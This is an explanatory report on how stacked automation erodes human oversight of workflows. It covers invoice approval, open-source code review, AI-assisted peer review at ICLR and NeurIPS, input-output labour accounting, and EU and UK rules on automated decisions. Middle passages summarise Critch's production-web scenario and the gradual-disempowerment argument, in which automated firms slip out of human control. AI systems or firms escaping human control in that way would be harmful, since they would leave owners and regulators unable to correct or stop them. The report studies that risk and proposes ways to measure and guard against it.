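A proposed pilot of 22 audits would take auditors about 1,000 hours and the company about 150, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit, not counting onboarding and access setup. Nobody has yet tried the method at a leading AI company, and the grading rules are untested. If every team passed, the teams might understand their work well, or the questions might be too easy. A pass also shows only that people could exercise judgement, since a researcher may fully understand a system and still approve whatever an agent recommends.

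### Human review in open-source AI projects

The same paper looks for signs of declining attention in public code. It covers 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations and compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the nine months to June 2026. AI left traces in 17% of the changes submitted in the last quarter of that period. The true share is higher because many tools leave no trace. The median regular contributor submitted about 17,700 lines in that quarter, up from 6,300 in early 2024.

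| Who or what made the change | Reviewed by another person, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, with no trace of AI | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| People or agents, with traces of AI | none detected | 71% | none detected | 1.4 |
| 42 accounts with very high output | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The share of changes that somebody reviewed showed no weakening of ordinary human review, but comments per thousand lines of reviewed code had fallen by more than half. Larger changes explain part of that fall. The average reviewed change with no trace of AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the number of comments on it fell by only about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.10. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which reviewers may reasonably skip.

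The 42 high-volume accounts are the clearest sign that work is outgrowing its reviewers. Their share of merged changes rose from under 5% in early 2024 to 15% in the second quarter of 2026. The study selected them by output alone, so it does not show how many used AI. Much of the fall in their review rate came from projects that joined the data later. In projects active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026.

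*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* uses such figures only to decide where to look, which seems right because they don't show whether the reviewers understood less.

### Reading the results together

No single test shows whether a person takes part, is needed and has influence. The next table gives four possible sets of results for someone in the invoice workflow.

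| Log | Absence drill | Seeded errors caught | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| She approves every invoice | Payments stop | 80 of 100 | She takes part, the work needs her, and she has influence |
| She approves every invoice | Payments stop | 5 of 100 | She takes part and the work needs her, but she has little influence |
| She approves every invoice | Payments go out after two days | 80 of 100 | She takes part and has influence, but the work does not need her |
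| She approves none | Payments stop the next day | No reviews to test | The work needs her, though she does not take part |

In the second case, payments stop only because the software waits for her to press a key, and the company could change that with one setting. Before changing it, the company should find out why she catches so few bad invoices. If she can explain in an audit what a bad invoice looks like, she may have too many to read. The ICO asks organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload. If she can't explain it, she needs training or better information. Removing her would make sense if neither helped and a random removal test found no benefit from her review.

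The fourth case could be the treasurer who funds the account and sets the payment limit. Seeded invoices cannot test her influence, but the auditors could have someone propose a plainly wrong limit and see whether she objects.

### How staff and managers could game the tests

People whose jobs or budgets depend on a result have reasons to influence it.

| Test | What staff could do | What managers could do |
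|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Make trivial corrections to look useful | Set a target for overrides, or punish them |
| Seeded errors | Warn each other, or learn what the seeds look like | Choose easy seeds to keep the check, or hard ones to end it |
| Random removal | Check the skipped invoices informally | Include only harmless cases, or stop counting before slow errors appear |
| Absence drill | Work ahead, or leave problems for the drill to expose | Choose a quiet week, or let supervisors fill in |
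| Reverse drill | Use a private chatbot, or work slowly | Pick simple invoices, or bring back former staff |
| Comprehension audit | Cram beforehand, or read out answers from an AI | Send the best talkers, or hire auditors who want to be hired again |

Most of these tricks become harder if internal auditors choose the cases and dates, and if the company writes down beforehand which results would lead it to keep, change or end the review. Punishing overrides needs a different remedy, because it changes the work as well as the measurement. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the regulator wanted reviewers to have the authority to override an AI system and to be confident that they would not suffer for it. A clerk who has seen a colleague reprimanded for delaying payments may recognise a seeded error and approve it anyway.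 The auditors would record a miss, and they would have to talk to her to learn that she had noticed the error.

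## What happens when such workflows connect across firms?

Even after running all these tests, a company knows only about its own half of each exchange. Every invoice it pays has already been through a workflow at the supplier, which may also have been buying automation tools. Suppose nobody handles 90% of the invoices at the company, and nobody handles 80% of them at its suppliers. If handling at one end is unrelated to handling at the other, 72% of invoices go from order to payment without human involvement. The true share could be as low as 70%, if staff at the two ends handle different invoices, or as high as 80%, if every invoice handled at the company was also handled at the supplier. Neither side can calculate the share from its own log.

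Each firm may also be relying on the other's staff to catch errors. When the company bought its approval tool, someone could reasonably have written that suppliers would report any underpayment. When a supplier automated its billing, someone there could have written that the customer's manager would query an overcharge. Each statement was true until the other firm automated its side. If two AI agents then settle the remaining mismatches by e-mail, no person is left in the exchange, and no manager at either firm had the authority to approve or refuse that for both firms.

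### AI-written papers and AI-written reviews

Measuring such a loss takes records from both sides, which firms rarely share. Academic peer review is an exception, because the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main AI conferences, keeps all papers and their reviews public, including rejected ones. Three or four researchers usually review and score each paper. An area chair then weighs the reviews and writes a metareview that recommends a decision. Authors can use AI to save time on writing, and reviewers can use it to save time on reading, so AI can end up judging AI-written work without anyone deciding that it should.

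Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for AI writing in both papers and their reviews. Their method finds the mixture of two lists of word frequencies, one from human-written abstracts and one from AI paraphrases of those abstracts, that best explains the words in a text. They counted a paper or review as AI-assisted if the AI part of the mixture was above 15%. The last column of the table shows how many paper-review pairs would have AI on both sides if reviewers used it equally often for every paper.

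| Conference | Pairs | AI-assisted paper | AI-assisted review | Both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 27,859 | 2.7% | 15.5% | 168 (0.6%) | 115 |
| ICLR 2025 | 46,555 | 3.2% | 26.7% | 517 (1.1%) | 395 |

The share of pairs with AI on both sides nearly doubled in a year, mainly because more reviewers used AI. In both years it was higher than expected by chance, perhaps because AI is popular with authors and reviewers in the same research areas. But a reviewer who formed her own opinion and had AI write it up would count as AI-assisted, so these pairs may still have involved human judgement. The method also relies on the vocabulary of OpenAI's models and may miss text from other companies' models.

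Sharma and colleagues found little evidence that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR favour AI-assisted papers in particular. On the conference's ten-point scale, AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. When the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, this 0.38-point gap shrank to about 0.10, which could be chance. Their explanation is that AI-assisted reviews give weak papers in general higher scores than other reviews do, and AI-assisted papers are more common among the weak ones.

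They also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write reviews without human help. It gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, regardless of its quality. A conference that collected only such reviews would have a full set of scores but hardly any information about which papers to accept. People who used AI for their reviews still distinguished good papers from bad ones, though less sharply than people who did not.

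Area chairs seem to have kept their influence as well. Up to 49% of the metareviews at ICLR 2025 were AI-assisted. GPT-4o read the reviews of 230 papers and recommended accepting 19% of them, whereas the area chairs had accepted 47%. Area chairs with AI-assisted metareviews had accepted 52%, so they were evidently not just adopting recommendations like GPT-4o's. A firm could make the same comparison by having its tool decide a batch of old cases alone and counting how often the outcome differs from the original.

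GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later systems may review better. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence used a newer model with a multi-stage process and web search to write an additional review of papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that in a survey with 5,834 responses, respondents preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. This preference does not show that AI reviews would select the right papers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) finds that AI reviews resemble each other and lack the range of views in human reviews, so three AI reviews of a paper may be little more useful than one.

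### How many reviews had no reviewer?

Estimates for ICLR 2026 are higher but disputed. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, classed 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found that 9% of papers were more than half AI text. Pangram sells the detector Emi used. To check for false positives, Emi ran it on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT was widely available, and it flagged none as fully AI-generated.

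*Sem-Detect* (2026) presents a rival to Pangram's detector and compares the two on reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. Pangram's detector classed 24% of these reviews as AI-generated and 32% as human work refined by AI, while Sem-Detect's figures were 5% and 61%. Both sets of results suggest that most reviews involved AI, but they differ on how much the reviewers left to it. If AI use by authors and reviewers were unrelated, about 1,400 of some 76,000 reviews would be fully AI-written reviews of mostly AI-written papers using Pangram's overall figure, or about 340 using Sem-Detect's.

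Authors' use of AI writing has grown quickly since then. NeurIPS (2026) ran Pangram's detector on samples of about 1,000 submissions from its datasets and evaluations track. The share of papers with at least half of their text flagged rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026. The level depends on the detector's settings. In the position paper track, the share with at least 90% flagged fell from 42.7% to 12.7% when the organisers had the detector judge passages of about 100 words instead of about 300.

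The conferences have responded. ICLR ran two detectors on all reviews and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The NeurIPS position paper track rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) under its rule that people must substantially write the papers. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) reported rejecting 497 papers because 398 reviewers linked to them had broken rules on AI use that they had agreed to. These organisers could act because they receive both the papers and the reviews. It is less clear whether the rules work. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 230 publications and institutional records and found strong evidence of large-scale AI use in both writing and reviewing, but much less evidence on how people adapt once a conference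 restricts it.

### Hiring and health insurance

In hiring, AI has made applications easier to send and less informative. Recruiters now process about 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021, according to data from the recruiting firm Ashby reported by Axios (2026). *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines the introduction of an AI cover-letter tool on Freelancer.com, an online labour market. Workers with access to the tool wrote letters that matched the job posts more closely. After its introduction, the correlation between a well-matched letter and a callback fell by 52%, and employers relied more on applicants' work histories. The applicants' tool changed what employers could learn from a letter, whether or not the employers used AI themselves.

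Such an exchange can improve as long as a person still makes the decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel at a firm that received 70,884 applications. The firm randomly assigned eligible applicants to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between them. Human recruiters evaluated all the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by AI received more job offers than those interviewed by people, and more of them started work and stayed for at least a short time.

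In health insurance, AI use by both insurers and doctors may add costs that no single business case would include. Many American insurers require treatments to be approved in advance, which is called prior authorisation. In a 2024 survey of 93 large health insurers, 84% used AI for some purpose, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, and doctors increasingly use it to prepare requests and appeal refusals. A Peterson Health Technology Institute report, summarised in Pennic's *The AI Arms Race* (2026), finds that AI reduces individual organisations' administrative work but does not lower costs across the system, and may raise them by leading to more requests and disputes.

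Suppose a request costs the hospital and the insurer $10 each in staff time, and AI reduces this to $2 each. Both save 80% per request, but if the number of requests rises sixfold, their total spending rises by 20%. These figures are invented. According to TechTarget's *AI arms race leading to prior auth problems, reimbursement cuts*, the institute's finding comes from a meeting of senior people in health care, technology, investment and government, so it is not a measurement either.

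### From two firms to an economy

Scott Alexander's essay *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), which he calls speculative, considers what would happen if most firms automated in this way. It imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company seeks profit, but the people in it also have other aims. Its inventor, for example, may believe that technology improves human life. The company then replaces the inventor with a program that optimises battery design, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a superintelligent business program. Each replacement makes financial sense but removes some of the human purposes the company used to serve. In an ascended economy, activity has gradually lost all connection to human control.

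Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described a similar scenario in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In it, automated companies form what he calls a production web, trading mostly with each other and growing faster than companies that wait for human decisions. Their managers and regulators can no longer follow what the companies do, but the goods are cheap and anyone who slows down loses business. Eventually the web uses up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

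Critch tells several versions of the story, including one in which firms automate management first and another in which they start with engineering. Competition leads to the same outcome in both, so preventing one kind of automation would not prevent that outcome. The invoice company likewise ended with the same untouched share regardless of the order in which it bought its tools. Critch's conclusion is less certain because it requires competition to keep pushing firms to automate at every stage, whereas the invoice company could have stopped after four purchases.

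Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from firms to states and culture, and their version does not require firms to become fully automated. They argue that people influence these institutions explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit summarises the central claim in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, writing that social systems serve people largely because people are useful to them, so we should expect the systems to serve people less well once human thinking is no longer useful. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sympathetic reader applies the same point to culture, arguing that so far only cultures that kept people economically productive could last, and that this limit would disappear if AI made human labour obsolete.

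The 1983 telephone strike is a small example of implicit influence weakening, because the strikers could put less pressure on AT&T than operators at manual exchanges could have. Kulveit and colleagues add that losses in one area can cause losses in another. For instance, if automated firms earn most of the money, they can use it to influence politics, which makes it harder for voters to regulate them.

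### Could people keep control without working?

People would still own the firms, buy their products, vote and regulate. Retired people have considerable power in many countries through their savings and votes, even without jobs, but their societies still depend on other people's work. States that live on oil revenue are a closer comparison to a society in which hardly anyone's work is needed. Their governments depend less on taxpayers, and many are not democratic, but Norway has stayed democratic with institutions it built before it found oil. If that comparison holds, people are more likely to keep strong legal rights that they establish before they lose their economic importance.

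The conferences' response to AI reviews also supports the objection, because organisers saw the problem and acted within one reviewing season. But they had advantages that a regulator of the wider economy would lack, such as a public record of both sides and the power to exclude anyone who broke the rules.

A fully automated firm might serve its owners perfectly, which is another difficulty for the argument. If the battery company's owners want safe batteries and steady dividends, and machines provide both at the lowest cost, there is nothing wrong with the company having no employees. A lack of workers therefore doesn't prove that owners have lost control. A more informative test would be whether the company follows their instructions, for example whether deliveries to a customer end after shareholders vote to stop them. Employees used to provide a further check by refusing orders or reporting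 misconduct, and owners who dismiss them need another way to learn what the company is doing.

Past automation also usually made people better off. After the change to dial telephones, young women could find other work because employers still needed people for clerical and service jobs. Gradual disempowerment concerns a time when AI can do those jobs too, so the telephone case is weak evidence either way. Much depends on whether some tasks will always need people, which also decides the outcome in Jones and Tonetti's model. If some tasks do, people would keep their wages and the implicit influence that comes with being needed.

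In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that people ever controlled these systems. He also points out that any one person has always been nearly powerless against the rest of society, but society hardly ever unites against one person. He sees no good argument that AI systems would unite against people, and expects rival systems to keep each other in check. This is a strong reply to fears that machines will conspire against people, but a weaker one to Critch's scenario, in which competition between firms causes the harm without any conspiracy.

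*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the mechanisms in gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and argues that these scenarios assume, explicitly or implicitly, that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, because people who are losing jobs and influence may strike, vote for restrictions or stop buying. A scenario has to explain why these reactions fail to slow the technology or come too late. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the argument for gradual disempowerment and writes that he knows of no good proposed solution.

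### Total labour content

None of these writers offers a numerical measure of how far an economy has moved in this direction. One candidate is *total labour content*, the human hours behind one unit of a product, including those spent at suppliers and at their suppliers. Economists calculate it from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s.

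Let *l* be the list of direct labour hours per unit at each firm, and let *A* be a table whose columns show what each firm uses from the others to make one unit. The total hours *v* consist of the direct hours and the total hours in the inputs:

*v* = *l* + *vA*, and therefore *v* = *l*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹

*I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The formula equals the sum *l* + *lA* + *lA*² + …, where each successive term goes back one more supplier.

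Suppose firm 1 makes batteries and firm 2 makes parts for them. Each unit of batteries takes firm 1 0.1 hours of labour and 0.5 units of parts. Each unit of parts takes firm 2 0.4 hours of labour and 0.2 units of batteries, which run its vehicles. One unit of batteries therefore requires 0.1 hours of work at firm 1 and 0.2 hours at firm 2. The batteries firm 2 uses to make those parts require another 0.01 hours at firm 1, and the parts in those batteries require 0.02 hours at firm 2. As further rounds are added, the total approaches 0.33 hours. Firm 2 then automates and cuts its direct labour to 0.04 hours per unit of parts.

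| Hours per unit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1, direct labour | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Firm 2, direct labour | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Firm 1, total labour content | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Firm 2, total labour content | 0.47 | 0.07 |

Firm 1's total falls by 60%, although the firm changed nothing. Its board would see the same staff doing the same work and could not tell from the firm's own records that most of the human work behind its batteries was gone.

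The measure also shows whether work has disappeared or moved to another firm, since a firm that appears to need no people may be buying their work from someone else. If firm 1 had instead transferred all its labour to firm 2, which then spent 0.6 hours on each unit of parts rather than 0.4, firm 1's direct labour would be zero but its total would still be 0.33.

### What the tables miss and what suppliers could add

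Statistical offices publish detailed input-output tables years after the period they cover, so an exchange that lost its people in 2026 could have run without them for a long time before the tables for that year appear. More frequent tables combine many kinds of firm into broad industries. The standard tables also treat machines and data centres as investments, so the labour of building them must be added separately. The labour behind imports is also missing unless the analyst has tables for the countries they come from.

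An industry average can hide an automated supplier. Suppose ten equally large firms make battery parts, and one cuts its labour to zero. The industry average falls only from 0.4 hours to 0.36, and a table based on that average would put firm 1's total at 0.31 hours. If firm 1 buys all its parts from the automated supplier, its true total is 0.11 hours.

Even accurate hours would not measure influence. A treasurer who spends an hour a month setting payment limits may affect more invoices than a clerk who presses a key all day. Total labour content also falls when a better machine lets the same people make twice as many batteries, even though their control is unchanged. A fall in labour content is therefore a reason to look for steps that no longer involve people, but it does not show by itself that anyone has lost influence.

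Declarations from suppliers could provide newer and more specific figures. Each supplier would declare the sum of its own hours per unit and the hours its suppliers had declared. Firms that supply each other, like the two in the example, would have to update their declarations repeatedly. If both started by declaring only their direct labour, firm 1's figure would go from 0.10 to 0.30, then to 0.31 and 0.33, so three updates would be nearly enough. A single total would also reveal less about a supplier's methods than a full list of its steps.

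The customer could also ask about three things that hours don't measure: at which steps a person can change or stop an order, how often someone did so last year, and whether the supplier's work on ordinary cases continues when its staff are away. Suppliers would need common definitions, because one might count the people who maintain its software while another counted only those who handle orders. They might also exaggerate human involvement if customers valued it, so an auditor should check some of the answers.

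For a single exchange, the two firms could each give an independent auditor a list of invoice numbers, labeled to show whether a person at that firm had touched each invoice. The auditor would match the lists and report only the share that no one had touched at either end. With the figures from the first example, a random sample of 2,000 invoices would give an estimate of 72%, plus or minus about two percentage points. This method depends on correct labels, and neither firm can assume its labels are correct while agents work under employees' accounts.

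## Would existing laws and purchasing rules notice?

The invoice company could lose its last human step without triggering any of Europe's main laws on automated decisions, because those laws protect individuals and most of its invoices come from other companies.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications a month from individuals. It has bought three AI tools: one copies incomes from payslips into a form, one sends back incomplete applications and one matches applicants to earlier records. A calculator with no AI in it then refuses anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of income. Clerks used to do all this, but now nobody handles an application. Whether a law applies depends on whether it regulates single tools, decisions or whole workflows.

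### Decisions about individuals

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, regulates decisions that meet three conditions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the decision must be about an individual, be based "solely" on automated processing, and have legal or similarly significant effects. The lender's refusals meet all three, even though the calculator contains no AI. A firm may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give her own view and contest the result.

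The word "solely" gives firms a reason to keep a person to sign whatever the software produces. European data protection regulators reject this practice in their guidance and require oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

Credit scoring raised a harder problem, because one firm calculates the score and another decides on the loan. The leading case is the EU Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

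The Court disagreed. Its order, as reported by the law firm Michalsons, was that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. The evidence was that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to the judgment as quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

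The Court feared a gap in protection if it judged each stage alone, treating the score as mere preparation and only the bank's refusal as a decision. SCHUFA would then have had no duties under Article 22, and the applicant could not have used her right to information about automated decisions to make SCHUFA explain the score. The bank generally could not have explained the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

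SCHUFA involved one score with great weight, and it is less clear how the ruling applies to several scores with moderate weight. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who passes at least two of three scores from different agencies, and 70% of applicants pass each score, independently of the others. The bank refuses everyone who fails two scores, but only 51% of those who fail a particular agency's score (1 − 0.7²), which is far from "almost all cases", so no single agency has clearly made a decision. If nobody at the bank reviews the results, Article 22 still applies to the bank, but the applicant again faces a firm that can't explain the scores.

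Article 22 therefore covers earlier steps in a workflow, but only those that lead to a decision about a particular person. It begins to apply when the last person with real influence over that decision stops exercising it, and it does not require the firm to record when that happened. Article 35 of the GDPR comes closer to covering the whole workflow. It requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing of personal data, and "processing" can mean a set of operations, so one assessment could cover everything from application to refusal. The firm must review the assessment when the risk changes. Removing the last clerk would probably be such a change, but someone has to notice that no clerks remain.

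The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that campaigns against the proposal, says it would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. Firms could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change.

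The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks begin only after the European Parliament has agreed on its own position. The original Article 22 was still the law in December 2026.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

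The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics).

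The new articles also allow more automation. A firm may make most significant decisions about people automatically if it informs them and lets them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

The UK test is about influence, so taking part in a decision isn't enough. A loan officer who can only press a key to release each refusal is hardly involved in a meaningful way. The test also applies to each decision separately, so the hiring manager who looked only at the 200 applicants her tool recommended was probably meaningfully involved in the decisions about them, but not in the 800 rejections.

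The UK definition is about the person at the end of the workflow, while the SCHUFA ruling extends the law to the firm that supplied the score. British courts may take SCHUFA into account but do not have to follow it. If a British lender nearly always follows a score without thinking, its own decisions count as automated, but it is less clear whether the credit agency also has duties.

Neither test sets a numerical threshold. A lender that follows a score in 99% of cases may be drawing on it strongly, or its staff may have checked every case and agreed. The lender would need evidence to show which, such as how often staff catch deliberately planted errors, but the law does not prescribe any such check.

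### Several exempt tools under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems. Its Annex III lists uses that normally make a system high-risk, including recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a completed human activity.
- It detects patterns in past decisions and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
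- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people can't be exempt.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these conditions narrowly. Software may sort visa documents into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates, but it loses the exemption if it labels documents as more or less useful. It may show an official the relevant legal provisions, but a recommendation on a specific case no longer counts as preparation. The provider, usually the supplier, decides whether its own product is exempt, and it must document its reasons before sale and enter the product in an EU database. The exemption frees both the supplier and the customer from the Act's high-risk duties.

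Each of the lender's three AI tools could plausibly qualify. The Act gives turning payslips into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, and the draft lists returning incomplete forms as another. The calculator is probably not an AI system. But suppose 700 of the 1,000 applicants can afford their loans, and the payslip reader makes 2% of them look too poor. The lender then wrongly refuses 14 people a month, although its AI tools have done only clerical work.

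Under the Commission's draft, several AI systems count as a single system if they form part of a larger one and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The combined system is high-risk if its intended purpose is on the Annex III list, even if its parts would be exempt on their own. The draft applies this rule to AI agents that work through linked actions. A part stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into outputs that materially influence the case. The payslip reader would fail this test because it supplies the income figure on which the refusal depends. The combination may also count as profiling, since it evaluates people's economic situation.

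On paper, then, several exempt tools cannot add up to an unregulated high-risk decision. In practice they might, because classification starts from the *intended purpose*, the use that a provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The lender's three suppliers would each describe one tool, and they might all be unaware of the calculator. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, an online checklist, also covers one system at a time.

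The lender itself might be legally responsible for the combination. Under Article 25, a firm that changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties. It is unsettled whether connecting three tools to a calculator counts as such a change, and the European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on that article. The classification guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

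An exemption can also lose its basis after the sale. Suppose a tool tidies up loan officers' written assessments, and its supplier claims the exemption for improving completed human work. If the lender later buys an AI system to write the assessments, the first tool no longer has any human work to improve, even though the tool itself has not changed. Its supplier may never learn of the second purchase.

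The draft also says that human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose is on the list, and that a supplier can't obtain an exemption just by requiring a human check. This removes one reason to add token approvals. It also means that a system classed as high-risk while a loan officer reviews its output stays high-risk after she leaves. Her departure doesn't change the classification and matters only under the Act's oversight rules.

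### Human oversight from December 2027

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the firm using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

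Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risk, context and autonomy. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, two people must generally confirm each match before anyone acts on it. The article has no such rule for loans or job applications, so a few employees who watch a dashboard and can stop the software might be enough, even if no one touches any individual case. The article mainly concerns what people are able to do, so a firm can meet much of it with good screens and permissions even if nobody overrides the system's decisions.

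None of these high-risk duties applied in December 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. One reason was that the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026. The new dates will not move automatically if the other standards are late too.

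Systems already in use on the relevant date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, and Legal 500 notes that this is judged for each type and model. A lender could therefore install three tools in 2026 and connect them in 2028 without changing any of them. The Act applies if the connected tools count as one new system, but it may not if each tool is judged separately.

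### How environmental law adds projects together

Environmental law has dealt with cumulative effects for longer. The EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive requires an assessment before authorities permit projects that are likely to have significant environmental effects. When authorities decide whether a smaller project needs an assessment, they must consider its effects together with those of other existing or approved projects.

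The Court of Justice's 1999 decision in *Commission v Ireland* shows why. Irish rules required an assessment for peat extraction only on areas of at least 50 hectares. Small-scale extraction had become mechanised and was destroying bogs of conservation value, but no peat project had ever been assessed. The Court held that a country may not set thresholds by size alone if this exempts whole classes of projects that are significant when taken together.

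In *Commission v Spain* (2004), Spain argued that a railway section of about 13 km was too short to need the assessment required for long-distance lines. The Court replied that this reasoning would let authorities avoid assessing any long line by cutting it into short sections.

The peat case is the better match for separate purchases, because the extraction was split among many projects, each undertaken for its own reasons. It suggests that a company should review each tool together with the tools it already has, and should not exempt a purchase just because it is small. All five invoice tools in the earlier example avoided review under the 1,500-hour limit, much as every peat project did under the Irish threshold.

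The comparison fails on permission, because an employee who connects two office tools may not need anyone's consent. Anyone who wants to build a railway needs consent from a public authority, which can find out what else is planned nearby. Cumulative assessment can also be unfair to whoever comes last, since the tenth peat digger may face a review because of damage the first nine caused. That unfairness matters less inside a company, where all the tools have the same owner.

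### Mergers and public contracts

The EU Merger Regulation treats deals between the same parties within two years as one deal, so a buyer and a seller can't keep a takeover below the turnover thresholds by dividing it into parts. The rule does not apply when a company buys ten small clinics from ten different owners.

Under their 2023 Merger Guidelines, the US competition agencies may examine a whole pattern of acquisitions. That same year, one of these agencies, the Federal Trade Commission, sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners, alleging that the company had bought more than a dozen anaesthesia practices in Texas to gain power over prices.

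The invoice company bought its tools over three years, probably from different suppliers. A purchasing rule like the EU merger rule would miss most of the accumulation, while one modelled on the American guidelines could catch it. Merger thresholds measure money, which is a reasonable first guide to market power, but in the invoice workflow the tool that saved the least time ended the manager's review.

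Public purchasing law also depends on contract value. EU rules forbid authorities to split a contract to keep it below the value at which the full tendering procedure applies, and require them to add up the values of regular contracts of the same type. A document reader and a payment service would usually count as different types. Even if an authority did add up their values, the total would determine which procedure it must follow but would not measure how many invoices a person still sees.

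### A purchasing rule for the whole workflow

A company could write a rule that uses human involvement as its threshold. It would have to review the whole workflow before any change that

- reduces human minutes per case to less than half of a fixed starting figure, or
- reduces the number of steps at which staff handle every case to one, or to none.

The size of the purchase would not matter. The starting figure has to stay fixed so that small savings add up. For the invoice company, half of the original 18 minutes is 9.

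| Purchase | Hours saved a month | Human minutes left | Steps at which staff handle every invoice | Review under a 1,500-hour rule | Review under the workflow rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | 667 | 14 | 5 | No | No |
| Matching tool | 1,000 | 8 | 3 | No | Yes |
| Bank's payment service | 500 | 5 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Supplier-query agent | 500 | 2 | 1 | No | No |
| Approval tool | 300 | 0.2 | 0 | No | Yes |

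The rule also works if the company buys the approval tool first and the supplier-query agent last. In that order, the matching tool cuts the time from 12.2 to 6.2 minutes and the bank's service cuts the number of steps from two to none, so both trigger a review. A rule that covered only tools that make judgements would miss the bank's service.

Software updates and other changes that never pass through the purchasing department have to count too, so the company should also calculate the figures every month. If a figure has crossed a threshold without a review, the company should hold the review then or switch the new function off. Contracts can help by requiring suppliers to give notice before they add automatic decisions.

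The rule should assign each workflow a process owner who signs the review and is accountable for the result. The owner should also have the power to refuse a tool, because otherwise their main role would be to take the blame when a payment went wrong.

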